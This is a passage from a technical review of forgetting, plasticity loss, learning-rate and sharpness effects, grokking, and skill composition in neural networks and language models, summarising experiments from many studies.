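Masip and colleagues studied crowding in a toy model that packs 80 features into 20 dimensions and learns five tasks in turn. When the tasks used separate features, the model forgot almost nothing, despite the crowding. The toy model stores each feature's direction in its own weights, so training on new features can't move the old ones, but features in a real network share weights in earlier layers. When the researchers added layers to the toy model, some forgetting appeared even between tasks with separate features, and tasks that shared features lost far more capacity.

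When the old and new tasks shared all their features, the drop in accuracy on old tasks depended on how the new task used those features. Old tasks lost 21% of their accuracy if the features meant the same thing in the new task, 33% if they meant the opposite, and 36% if they were active but irrelevant. When the meanings matched, training a new readout recovered almost all the lost accuracy, because the features had only grown stronger than the old readout was trained for. When the meanings were opposite, old tasks still lost 16% with a new readout, even though the features had gained capacity. Training had changed how the features were packed together, so interference that used to cancel out no longer did.

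Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, looked for the features most at risk. They generated data from 50 hidden features, gave each task its own subset, and trained a network that had to squeeze them all through a layer with as few as five dimensions. Training also replayed some old examples. For each feature they tracked its length $R$ and its overlap $S$, the sum of the squared projections of all other features onto its direction. These two numbers determine the allocated capacity:

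$$C = \frac{R^2}{R^2 + S}$$

With an overlap of 1, a feature of length 2 has a capacity of 0.8, while one of length 0.5 has a capacity of 0.2. The features that shrank fastest had low capacity because they were weak and heavily overlapped. Strong features shrank little even where overlap was high. Overlap grew as tasks accumulated, apart from a brief dip at the start of each task. Wasilewski and colleagues measured feature length, not accuracy, and their fitted equations varied between runs, so the general pattern is more reliable than its exact shape.

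Evidence from more realistic networks is limited. Masip and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on pairs of CIFAR-10 categories. When each task had its own output layer, the important old features mostly shrank, and overlap changed little. Overlap mattered more when the tasks shared one output layer, as in a language model. The crosscoder could list only 192 features for a layer with 128 dimensions, so it may have missed much of the overlap.

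### Networks that set capacity aside

Some designs fix in advance which weights gradient descent can change. *Progressive Neural Networks* (2016) gives each new task its own column, a fresh network with random weights, and freezes the earlier columns. Connections run from the old columns to the new one but not back. The new column can use the old features, transform them or ignore them without affecting performance on the old tasks. The drawback is that the network grows with every task.

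The new column also receives features from every earlier task, including irrelevant ones, which can make it learn worse than it would alone. *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (2026) therefore puts an adjustable gate on each old column's contribution. It also restricts each connection to a few dimensions. In a column 512 units wide, a full connection needs 262,144 weights, while one restricted to eight dimensions needs 8,192. The gates also indicate how much each earlier skill contributes to the new one.

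In *Continual Learning of Dynamical Systems in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Hashemi, Durstewitz and Koppe (2026) achieve something similar in a network of fixed size. Their method, recyclable unit gating, gives each free unit a gate between 0 and 1, and a penalty closes the gates of units that the task doesn't need. After training, they freeze the units whose gates are above 0.5 and reset the rest for the next task. Frozen units can send signals to new ones, but the reverse connections stay at zero.

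The network has to solve a new task with old features, new units or both, and every new unit has a price. The balance is visible in the weights. Hashemi and colleagues compared the typical size (root mean square) of the connections from old units with that of the connections among the task's own units:

$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{\mathrm{RMS}(W_{\text{old}\to\text{new}})}{\mathrm{RMS}(W_{\text{new}\to\text{new}})}$$

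They trained networks to reproduce the motion of four physical systems in turn. In one sequence, all four were versions of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, with a single parameter changed. In the other, the systems had different equations. The transfer ratio was significantly higher for the related systems. For those systems, allowing connections from old units also gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of units used, but it gave no clear advantage for the unrelated ones.

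This is good evidence that a network draws more on old units when the tasks are related, even if it can't alter them. But the penalty on transfer connections may have differed between sequences, because each used the training settings that worked best for it. Large connections also show only that signals pass from old units to new ones. Testing whether the new task needs those signals would take an ablation.

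The unrelated sequence used about 63 of the network's 160 units. An earlier method that prunes inactive units after training used about 124 and ran out of free units in three of ten runs. In a larger test, a network of 1,024 units learned the walking patterns of 12 people, one after another, with just under half of its units. Recycling only delays running out of units, because the method never releases a frozen unit. The method also requires the boundaries between tasks to be identified, and these are often unclear when a language model trains on mixed data.

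### When idle units stop learning

An idle unit isn't always available for a new task. If a ReLU unit outputs zero on every example, its slope is zero too, so its weights receive no gradient and training can't reactivate it. The idle unit in the two-unit student, however, had small weights that could still grow.

This is one possible cause of loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) that networks trained by standard methods on long sequences of image and reinforcement-learning tasks gradually got worse at learning, until they did no better than a shallow network.

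Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same decline in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the word embeddings. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and measured how quickly it learned. At first, more training on other languages usually helped. Eventually every model began to learn Vietnamese more slowly, though the changes were small, often around 1%.

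Larger models held out for longer. If $P$ is the number of parameters, the decline began after about

$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83}$$

blocks of 5 billion tokens. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters, the fitted curve predicts that it would start after about 1.8 trillion tokens, although the largest model in the experiment was only a third of that size. Abrupt switches between languages were not the only cause, since three of the smaller models also declined when all eight languages were mixed together throughout.

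The number of idle units grew in some models. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues counted a unit as dormant if its average activity was at most 1% of its layer's average. By this measure, over 95% of the units in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model became dormant, as did nearly 80% in one layer of the 106-million-parameter model. Both models were getting worse at learning, even though dormant units might look like spare capacity. Dormancy can't fully explain the decline, because the 12-million-parameter model declined more than either of them and its share of dormant units did not rise after the fifth cycle.

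One remedy, continual backpropagation, resets units that have been inactive for a while. Another is stronger weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights. Both could damage old abilities. Masip and colleagues point out that weight decay can weaken features that a new task doesn't use, even though those features get no gradient from the task. Resetting is risky if units are tested for inactivity on too narrow a range of data. The dormancy figures above come from Vietnamese text alone, so some of the units that looked idle may have been useful for Russian or Japanese.

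## How the learning rate changes the outcome

Developers can rarely change how much spare capacity a finished model has, but they choose a learning rate every time they train it further. In language models of about a billion parameters, this choice affects both how long training takes and how much of the base model remains afterward.

### The same loss with different damage

Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3, using models with about one billion parameters each. They trained the models on the preferred replies from Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations in which people chose between two answers. Each run held its learning rate constant after a 20-step warm-up, so that later changes in the rate couldn't affect the comparison. During training, they measured average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of science and common sense, which the fine-tuning did not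 target.

Every model lost accuracy on these tests. At the same training loss, the models trained at higher rates had lost more.

The models' internal representations had also moved further. Rofin and colleagues measured this by finding the $k$ directions along which a layer's activations vary most, in the base model and in the fine-tuned one. Each set of directions spans a flat slice through the space of possible activations, and the mean principal angle measures the tilt between the two slices. To compute it, they found the closest pair of directions, one from each slice, recorded the angle between them, repeated this with the remaining dimensions, and averaged the $k$ angles. For example, if two planes share one direction and are otherwise at right angles, the angles are 0° and 90°, and the mean is 45°.

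The angle grew during fine-tuning, and at any given training loss it was larger for higher learning rates. In Gemma 3, it correlated almost perfectly with a second measure based on a dictionary of about 16,000 features. A larger angle doesn't prove that old features were lost, because a strong new feature can push a weaker old one out of the top $k$ directions without damaging it. The falling test scores are better evidence of damage.

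### Why larger steps cause more drift

Rofin and colleagues looked for the cause in the first 100 updates of OLMo 1, since much of the rotation happened early. For each update, they tested mixtures of the weights before and after it to see what a smaller step in the same direction would have done. As the step size increased, the angle rose roughly in proportion, while the training loss fell quickly at first and then levelled off.

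Suppose a small step rotates the representations by 1 unit and lowers the loss by 0.10, while a step four times as large rotates them by 4 units and lowers the loss by 0.25. Lowering the loss by 1 then takes ten small steps, which rotate the representations by 10 units in total, or four large steps, which rotate them by 16.

This argument leaves something out, because a run of small steps also brings diminishing returns as it approaches a minimum. If the loss depended on only one weight, small and large steps that never overshot the minimum would reach a given loss at exactly the same point. The difference appears when some directions are steeper than others. Take the loss

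$$L = 5x^2 + \tfrac12 y^2$$

and start at $x = y = 1$. Each step multiplies $x$ by $1 - 10\eta$ and $y$ by $1 - \eta$.

| Learning rate $\eta$ | Each step multiplies $x$ by | Steps until the loss is below 0.5 | Distance moved in $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 17 | 0.16 |
| 0.19 | −0.9 | 11 | 0.90 |

At the low rate, nearly all the improvement comes from the steep direction, $x$, and $y$ hardly moves. At the high rate, $x$ jumps back and forth across the valley and shrinks no faster per step than at the low rate, while $y$ moves most of the way to zero. If an old skill depends on $y$, the high rate damages that skill much more for the same final loss.

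Rofin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a diagonal linear network, where each input is one feature. The pretrained network used 44 of the 100 features. The new task needed 23 of those and 23 others, so 21 were useful only for the old task. There were fewer training examples than features, so many different solutions could fit the data. All the runs reached nearly zero training error, but those with large learning rates lost more of the 21 features useful only for the old task.

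The new task's true rule doesn't use those features, so a network that keeps them can fit the training examples and still make mistakes on new ones. The language-model comparison matches models by training loss, which likewise doesn't establish how well they perform on new examples. Rofin and colleagues say they therefore can't recommend how to balance forgetting against performance on new examples of the fine-tuning task.

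### Sharpness

Whether a learning rate counts as high depends on the model. In the example above, a rate of 0.21 would multiply $x$ by −1.1 at each step, so $x$ would grow without limit. The highest stable rate is 2 divided by the curvature in the steepest direction, here 2/10. That largest curvature is the sharpness of the loss: how fast the slope changes along the direction in which it changes fastest. (Formally, it is the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.)

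A sharper loss acts like a higher learning rate. If the curvature in $x$ rose from 10 to 10.5 and the rate stayed at 0.19, $x$ would shrink by only 0.5% per step while $y$ kept moving. Rofin and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned OLMo 1 from different pretraining checkpoints at a fixed learning rate. Later checkpoints were sharper, and a step at the same rate rotated their representations further and was more likely to overshoot the lowest loss.

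Sharpness can also make a given movement more harmful. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, start from the fact that the slope of the pretraining loss is small by the end of pretraining, so curvature should account for most of the damage:

$$\text{forgetting} \approx \tfrac12\, d^2 \kappa$$

Here $d$ is the distance the weights move during fine-tuning and $\kappa$ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in that direction. Doubling $d$ quadruples the estimated damage. For fine-tuning on code, this estimate was usually too high, and it became less accurate as the learning rate rose. It is therefore more useful as a rough upper bound than as a prediction, especially at high learning rates, where forgetting is worst.

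### Why longer pretraining can make forgetting worse

More pretraining usually gives a better base model, but it can make the fine-tuned model worse. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) call this catastrophic overtraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B on Anthropic-HH from several points in its pretraining. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on instruction following and about 2% lower on a set of science questions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. The 3-trillion-token version performed roughly as well as one pretrained on half as much text. A 7-billion-parameter model showed no decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

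Rofin and colleagues attribute the effect to learning-rate decay, the usual practice of lowering the rate towards the end of pretraining. In many networks, sharpness rises during training until it reaches about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and then stays near that limit. Cutting the rate from 0.01 to 0.001 would raise the limit from 200 to 2,000. Language models use adaptive optimisers, for which the limit takes a different form, so the prediction needed testing.

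Computing the true sharpness of a large model is impractical, so Rofin and colleagues estimated it by adding tiny random changes to all the weights and measuring the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after. This estimate closely tracked true sharpness in a model with 14 million parameters, and it rose during pretraining in five larger models. Two of the five, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, had trained at a constant learning rate before a final decay. Their estimated sharpness stayed flat until the decay began, then climbed steeply. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning and the rotation of the model's representations jumped at the same point.

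The timing suggests that learning rate decay causes sharpness, but a direct test didn't confirm it. Rofin and colleagues resumed SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the second half. Sharpness should have risen in the second run, but it was similar in both and, if anything, fell slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that switching to different training text disturbed it, and they don't claim to have shown that decay causes sharpness.

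Learning rate decay is also unlikely to be the only cause of overtraining. Springer and colleagues pretrained small models on between 4 and 128 billion tokens and decayed the learning rate to zero in every run. The models with more pretraining still lost more performance when they were fine-tuned at a fixed learning rate.

The link between sharpness and forgetting is better supported, because Watts and colleagues changed sharpness deliberately. They used sharpness-aware minimisation, which at each step nudges the weights in the direction that raises the loss, measures the slope there, and applies the resulting update to the original weights. This favours flat regions, where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. In a model with 60 million parameters trained this way, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by 0.1, compared with 0.5 in an ordinary model that had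 learned the code equally well. The curvature along the direction of fine-tuning was also lower.

Using the method on OLMo-2-1B for only the last 50 billion tokens of training, after 4 trillion tokens of ordinary training, reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on a set of mathematics problems and by 35% after instruction tuning. The base model was slightly worse before fine-tuning, however. The method did not reduce forgetting after fine-tuning on music data, and nobody has explained why.

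Changing the pretraining learning rate has similar effects. Watts and colleagues found less forgetting after pretraining with higher peak rates or shorter decays, even when these changes made the base model worse. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) removed the decay. The resulting models sat in flatter regions of the loss landscape and scored below the best models trained with decay before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, they scored 0.3 points higher than those models at 1 billion parameters and 1.1 points higher at 8 billion. These scores reflect both old knowledge and newly learned instruction-following, so they don't measure forgetting alone.

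A rival explanation is that overtrained models have no spare capacity. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, pretrained a model with 6 million parameters on 17,000 tokens per parameter and then trained it on Spanish. It could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English, even with a penalty on changing its old predictions. The same penalty let a model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter learn Spanish without losing English.

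Capacity can't explain all of the forgetting. Marek and colleagues also pretrained models of the same size to the same loss at different learning rates, and those trained at higher rates later forgot less. Both explanations may be partly right. A flatter model probably forgets less, but it is still unclear how much of catastrophic overtraining comes from learning-rate decay and how much from limited capacity.

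### Overwriting old features and building new ones

A high learning rate might overwrite old features, and it might also help the network build new ones. These are separate effects, although rich training often produces both. A rate low enough to protect the old features may leave the new task unlearned.

*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures learning and forgetting separately. The new task was to learn facts about 200 invented authors, which could not have appeared in the pretraining data. Four general tests of knowledge, common sense and instruction-following measured how much existing ability the models lost.

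| Model | Learning rate | Accuracy on the new facts | Average change on the four older tests, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before fine-tuning | 53.5% | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Standard | 83.5% | −9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Small | 65.8% | −1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Adjusted to the loss | 83.3% | +0.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Before fine-tuning | 52.8% | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Standard | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Small | 69.5% | −1.4 |
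| Llama-3-8B | Adjusted to the loss | 84.3% | −1.2 |

The small rate prevented most of the forgetting, but also more than half of the learning in Qwen3-4B. The adjusted rate avoided this trade-off by setting

$$\eta = \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{L}}$$

where $L$ is a running average of the training loss and $\kappa$ is now a constant that the researchers tune. A loss of 4 halves the rate compared with a loss of 1, and a loss of 0.25 doubles it, up to a cap. The reasoning is that a high loss allows large gradients. Under fairly standard assumptions, Prashant and colleagues prove that the damage from one small step is at most roughly proportional to $\eta\sqrt{L}$, so their schedule keeps this limit constant. They don't show that actual forgetting comes close to the limit. Still, the result fits the finding that representations rotate fastest at the start of fine-tuning, when the loss is high. It also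 suggests that a relatively high rate does less harm once the model has nearly learned the task.

High learning rates also do less harm when training includes old material. Marek and colleagues found that mixing in pretraining text let their small models learn quickly at a high rate with little forgetting. Without that text, lowering the rate reduced forgetting only up to a point. Lowering it further made training take proportionally more steps without reducing forgetting.

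When the learning rate is too low, a model's failure at the new task can look like a defect in the base model. *Experiment 950*, a report from the open-model project Marin, describes an 8-billion-parameter model that was very bad at following instructions after fine-tuning, although the same recipe had worked for OLMo and Llama 3. Many of the problems went away when the team tried much higher rates, but the team also fixed some formatting bugs at around the same time, so the higher rates may not explain all of the improvement.

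Accuracy on invented authors isn't enough to tell whether the model built new features or recombined old ones. Boursier and Flammarion provide better evidence because their two-layer network demonstrably lacks one feature. When the output weights learn fast and the hidden weights learn slowly, each hidden unit changes direction but not length, at a speed inversely proportional to the square of its length. For the same error signal, a unit of length 0.1 turns 100 times as fast as a unit of length 1, so the weak spare unit turns sooner than the stronger ones.

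Refitting the output weights after fine-tuning and testing the network on its original task showed that the two-speed method had barely overwritten the old features, unlike a single learning rate for all layers. Training only the output weights also protected the old features, but the network then couldn't learn the missing feature, and its error on new examples stopped falling. Penalizing changes to the hidden weights worked about as well as the two-speed method. Applying the penalty to the output weights too made the results much worse, since those weights have to readjust while the new feature forms.

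Both successful methods needed many more passes through the data than ordinary fine-tuning. The two-speed proof also covers fewer cases than the experiments might suggest, since it requires the number of inputs to be at least on the order of the square of the number of old features. With fewer inputs, the spare unit may start in a direction that leads it to the wrong solution. Large language models have many layers between input and output, so it isn't obvious where the slow part should end and the fast part begin.

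## How the complexity of the needed computation matters

Boursier and Flammarion's network had only one missing feature to learn. Most new tasks require more, and one might expect training to reuse existing circuits when a new computation would be complex to build. "Complex" can mean that a circuit needs many steps in a row, that it needs large weights to give a confident answer, or that few of its parts exist yet. A computation can be complex in one of these senses but not another. For example, long division has many steps, but a network that can already multiply, subtract and compare has most of the parts.

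### Many steps in a row

Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, studied chains of lookups. Suppose a prompt states that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, then asks on what day John plays. The model has to supply from memory that a quarterback plays football. In the formal version, the answer alternates between $k$ lookup tables $\pi_i$ stored in the weights and $k$ tables $\sigma_i$ given in the prompt:

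$$f(x) = (\sigma_k\circ\pi_k\circ\cdots\circ\sigma_1\circ\pi_1)(x)$$

A transformer can follow a chain of $k$ lookups with $\log_2 k + 1$ layers, because each layer can join two half-length chains. But to learn this from full-length chains alone, a broad class of learning methods used to model gradient descent needs a number of examples or an amount of computing time that grows exponentially with $k$. If the training data also includes chains of length 1, 2, 4 and so on, both grow only polynomially, whether the short chains come first or are mixed in throughout. The target computation is equally long in both cases, but the short chains let the network build it from pieces that already work.

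Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure the largest jump that learning requires. Take $d$ inputs that are each 1 or −1, of which only four matter, and compare two targets:

$$z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad z_1z_2z_3z_4$$

A target function whose first term depends on one input, and whose later terms each add just one more, is far easier to learn than a target in which any three of the inputs give no information about the answer. This is true even though the first function looks more complicated, because its first term makes the gradient point clearly to one input and the others can be added one at a time. For the second function, the gradient's correlation with the relevant inputs at the start of training is of order $d^{-3/2}$ for $d$ inputs, or about 0.001 for 100 inputs.

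The leap complexity of a target is the largest number of new inputs that any one term adds when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. It is 1 for the first target and 4 for the second. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that training takes about $d^{\max(\text{leap}-1,\,1)}$ steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100 steps for the first target and a million for the second when $d = 100$. They proved a version of this conjecture for two-layer networks with a modified training procedure. In a simulation with ordinary training, the loss fell in stages separated by plateaus, as the network learned to use each new group of inputs.

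Their networks started from random weights, so the helpful parts formed during the same run. A base model that already represents $z_1z_2z_3$ should need a much smaller jump to learn the full product, but they did not test this.

### Output per unit of weight

Two circuits that answer every training example correctly can differ in how large their weights must be. A leading explanation of grokking is based on this difference. In grokking, a network first reaches perfect accuracy on its training examples while failing on new ones, then learns to answer the new ones too after much more training.

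Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, describe a competition between a circuit that memorises the training examples and a general circuit that computes the answer. Weight decay adds a penalty on the size of all the weights $\theta$ to the ordinary loss:

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits, the scores from which a network computes its answer probabilities, with small weights. Suppose each circuit can give the right answer a logit of 10, but the memorising circuit needs weights of total size 20 and the general one needs 10. The weight penalty is then $200\alpha$ for the memorising circuit and $50\alpha$ for the general one. Gradient descent can therefore keep lowering the loss long after training accuracy is perfect by strengthening the general circuit and weakening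 the memorising one.

The delay arises because the general circuit grows more slowly. Varma and colleagues tested this explanation in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, each multiplied by an adjustable strength. The strength was a product of two weights, and the memorising table started with a larger one, the same kind of head start that old features have in a diagonal network. The simulation produced grokking, but error on new examples never fell when they made the general table the less efficient one, and it fell without a delay when both tables learned at the same speed.

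A memorising circuit needs more weight for each extra example, while a general one does not. Varma and colleagues confirmed this in small transformers trained on addition modulo 113, using random labels to produce networks that could only memorise. Below some critical number of examples, memorising should therefore need less weight than the general solution. They took networks that had learned the general solution from the full set of sums and continued training them on a small part of it. When that part contained fewer examples than a sharp threshold, accuracy on the remaining sums fell to near zero. The threshold was the same whatever the strength of weight decay. This forgetting, which they call ungrokking, is unusual because the later data contained nothing new and nothing that conflicted with the general circuit. Narrow fine-tuning data could in principle have the same effect on a language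 model, given enough training.

Weight decay affects when grokking occurs. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs at each of eight weight decay strengths, with no grokking at strengths of 0.01 or less. At 0.1 every network generalised, after about 12,700 steps on average, and at 1.0 the average was 2,100. At 5.0 none generalised because the penalty was too strong. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), all 14 tracked runs with a real delay between memorising and generalising had smaller weights when they generalised than when they had finished memorising, and those whose weights shrank faster generalised sooner.

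Grokking doesn't require weight decay, however. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on modular arithmetic without it, in networks whose weights kept growing, and presents this as evidence against the efficiency account. The result refutes the idea that weights have to shrink, but is weaker evidence about which circuit is more efficient. Without a penalty, larger logits keep lowering the loss, so the weights would grow under either circuit. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete for grokking without weight decay, and suspect that gradient descent has its own, weaker preference for efficient circuits. Other researchers have applied the efficiency account to values, to explain why training on narrow misbehaviour can make a model misbehave broadly.

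### Pope's hypothesis and Shah's reply

An earlier proposal doesn't depend on weight decay. Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, argued that gradient descent favours general circuits because they contribute to correct answers on more of the training examples. For instance, training reinforces an attention head that stores two examples twice as often as a head that memorises only one, so the shared head recovers sooner when other examples disturb it. "General" here means only that a circuit serves many training examples, so even a memorising circuit can be more or less general. In Pope's account, grokking is the gradual merging of many shallow circuits into fewer, broader ones.

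Rohin Shah, later one of Varma's co-authors, replied that such merging probably is how most networks learn, and that it would explain why their loss usually falls smoothly. He thought grokking needed a different explanation because it is rare. It turned up in simple mathematical tasks, where there may be no intermediate solutions between memorising and the true rule. Shah also thought grokking was slow because a network that already answers its training examples correctly gets tiny gradients. If so, a much higher learning rate should speed up grokking once it has begun.

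Tom Lieberum tried this on modular addition, and a tenfold increase cut the generalising phase from roughly 1,700 steps to 150. But in Pope's runs, a fiftyfold increase helped while a tenfold increase prevented generalisation, and no increase worked on a task with permutations. Shah conceded that the prediction had failed. Pope thought neither account had predicted the results.

Nobody in the exchange measured whether general circuits receive more reinforcement, so Pope's mechanism remains a plausible guess. If it is correct, later training would constantly reinforce circuits that help with most of the new examples, while circuits that help with few of them would drift.

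### Two strategies that share a layer

A network can also switch strategies without replacing the whole circuit. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to label pictures of handwritten characters. Each short sequence contained two pictures, each followed by its label, and then a third picture to be labelled. One of the first two always showed the same character as the third. Each of the 12,800 characters kept its label throughout training.

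The network could find the matching picture in the prompt and copy the label beside it, which is in-context learning. Or it could store all the character–label pairs in its weights, look for the correct label among the two in the prompt, and copy that one. Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the prompt to tell which strategy the network was using. Early in training, the network followed the swapped labels. Between about 3 million and 20 million sequences, it gradually switched from in-context learning to using the stored labels.

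The network reused its second-layer heads, which find a label and copy it to the output, and these stayed much the same throughout. It modified its first-layer heads, which had been passing information from each picture to the label after it and now attended to their own position instead. Singh and colleagues showed this by swapping weights between checkpoints, the saved copies of a network from different points in training. Earlier checkpoints, except those from the very start, behaved almost as before when given the final second-layer weights. Later checkpoints given an earlier first layer went back to the earlier behaviour.

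The shared layer also explains why in-context learning appeared at all. Networks trained from scratch on data that only in-context learning could solve made little progress for a long time. They learned quickly when given the second layer from a fully trained network, even though that network no longer used in-context learning. That layer might still have carried traces of the earlier in-context phase, so Singh and colleagues repeated the test with layers from a network that had learned only the stored-label strategy. These also helped, but only if taken from between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Before that the layer was too unformed, and afterwards it was probably too specialised. Learning the stored-label strategy therefore helped in-context learning to form, before the stored-label strategy replaced it.

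A small model reproduces this pattern. Gradient descent adjusts four vectors to minimise

$$\big(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu\big)\,\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2$$

where stars mark the target values and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. The vectors $b$ and $c$ are the shared parts, $a$ belongs to in-context learning, and $d$ belongs to the stored labels. The vector $d$ is eight times as long as $a$, which makes it slower to learn. The last term penalises having both at once, and a positive $\mu$ means that in-context learning never quite removes the error. If $\mu$ is zero, the faster strategy should win for good. Singh and colleagues tested this by making the matching picture identical to the one to be labelled, so that matching became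 exact, and in-context learning then persisted.

The strategy that won in the original setting was not the simpler one, since it had to store 12,800 associations. It won because it fitted the data slightly better. Weight decay may instead favour in-context learning. Varma and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Singh's group in which in-context learning stayed strong when training included weight decay, as Varma and colleagues' efficiency account would suggest.

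### Combining skills the model already has

Researchers can test whether a language model has the skills a task requires by training each skill separately. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with invented biographies in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*. One skill was recalling facts stored in the weights, and the other was using new facts given in the prompt. The combined task required both. For example, the prompt might name a magazine's new editor and ask for the occupation of the editor's business partner, which the model had to work out from facts it had memorized.

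A model with 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned directly on the combined task, scored 90% on familiar chains of relations but 18% on chains containing a relation it had not been trained on. Fine-tuning on the two separate skills instead gave 35% and 24%. Reinforcement learning on the combined task then roughly doubled the scores of the model with both skills. Models with only one skill gained much less, as did models fine-tuned on 10% or 20% of the combined questions. These last models started from about the same score as the model with both skills, which suggests that the starting score does not explain the difference in gains.

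To find out whether reinforcement learning had produced anything new, Cheng and colleagues used pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If reinforcement training only makes existing solutions more likely, the original model should catch up with the reinforced one given enough attempts. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 512 attempts (pass@512), while one that succeeds once in ten thousand has a 5% chance. The model that had practised the combined task caught up with its reinforced version by 32 attempts, but the model trained on separate skills was still well behind its reinforced version at 512.

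Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning created a new way of combining the skills. That may be too strong, because a gap that persists at 512 attempts could also mean that the solution was very rare before training, not absent. The types of errors did change, though. Before reinforcement learning, 86% of the analysed failures involved facts in the prompt, and the first mistake came on average 18.5% of the way through the reasoning. Afterwards, 70% involved recalled facts, and the first mistake came on average 72% of the way through. The study did not trace which attention heads carried out each skill, so it is unknown whether the model used the same heads before and after.

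*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tests whether two measurements of the base model, taken before reinforcement learning, can predict such gains. The first is how reliably the model performs each basic operation on its own, with the weakest result taken as the score. The second is how often it produces a complete solution across many attempts. The tasks used five-digit strings and two operations. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry, so F followed by G turns 26647 into 66472 and then 96472. Each problem combined two to four operations, and reinforcement learning rewarded only fully correct solutions.

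| Training before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B: accuracy before → after | Gemma-3-1B: before → after | Qwen2.5-1.5B: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combined examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
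| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

Two of the three models learned nothing, even though they performed both operations almost perfectly, because they never produced a complete solution and so never received a reward. Gemma was the exception. According to its training logs, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

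Knowing the basic operations seems to make complete solutions easier to reach. A hundred combined examples were enough to get all three models started if they already knew G, but had no effect on models that didn't. Qu doesn't claim that knowing the operations improves the prediction once the rate of complete solutions is known.

### Skills that don't fit together

Separately learned parts may also be incompatible. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) describes skills stored as soft prompts, short blocks of learned input vectors that steer a model without changing its weights. One skill shifted a string of digits to the left, another swapped neighbouring digits, and others edited records. When two blocks shared a single prompt, the model's average accuracy at performing both operations was at most 7.6%. Average accuracy was between 88% and 100% when the model applied one skill, wrote out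 the result and applied the other in a second call.

Training a skill alongside a particular partner fixed the problem for that partner, raising median accuracy on such pairs to 98.0% and 95.3% on two models. Replacing the partner with another block that had learned the same operation independently, and that scored at least 90% by itself, reduced accuracy to 12.7% and 0.5%. The skill had adapted to one implementation of its partner's operation and rarely worked with a different one.

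Repairing a failed pair could also damage the original skills. After training on eight combined examples, the edited skill's median accuracy on its own task was between 1% and 23%, depending on the model. Also training on the original task during the repair kept this accuracy at about 89% or higher, but used twice as many examples.

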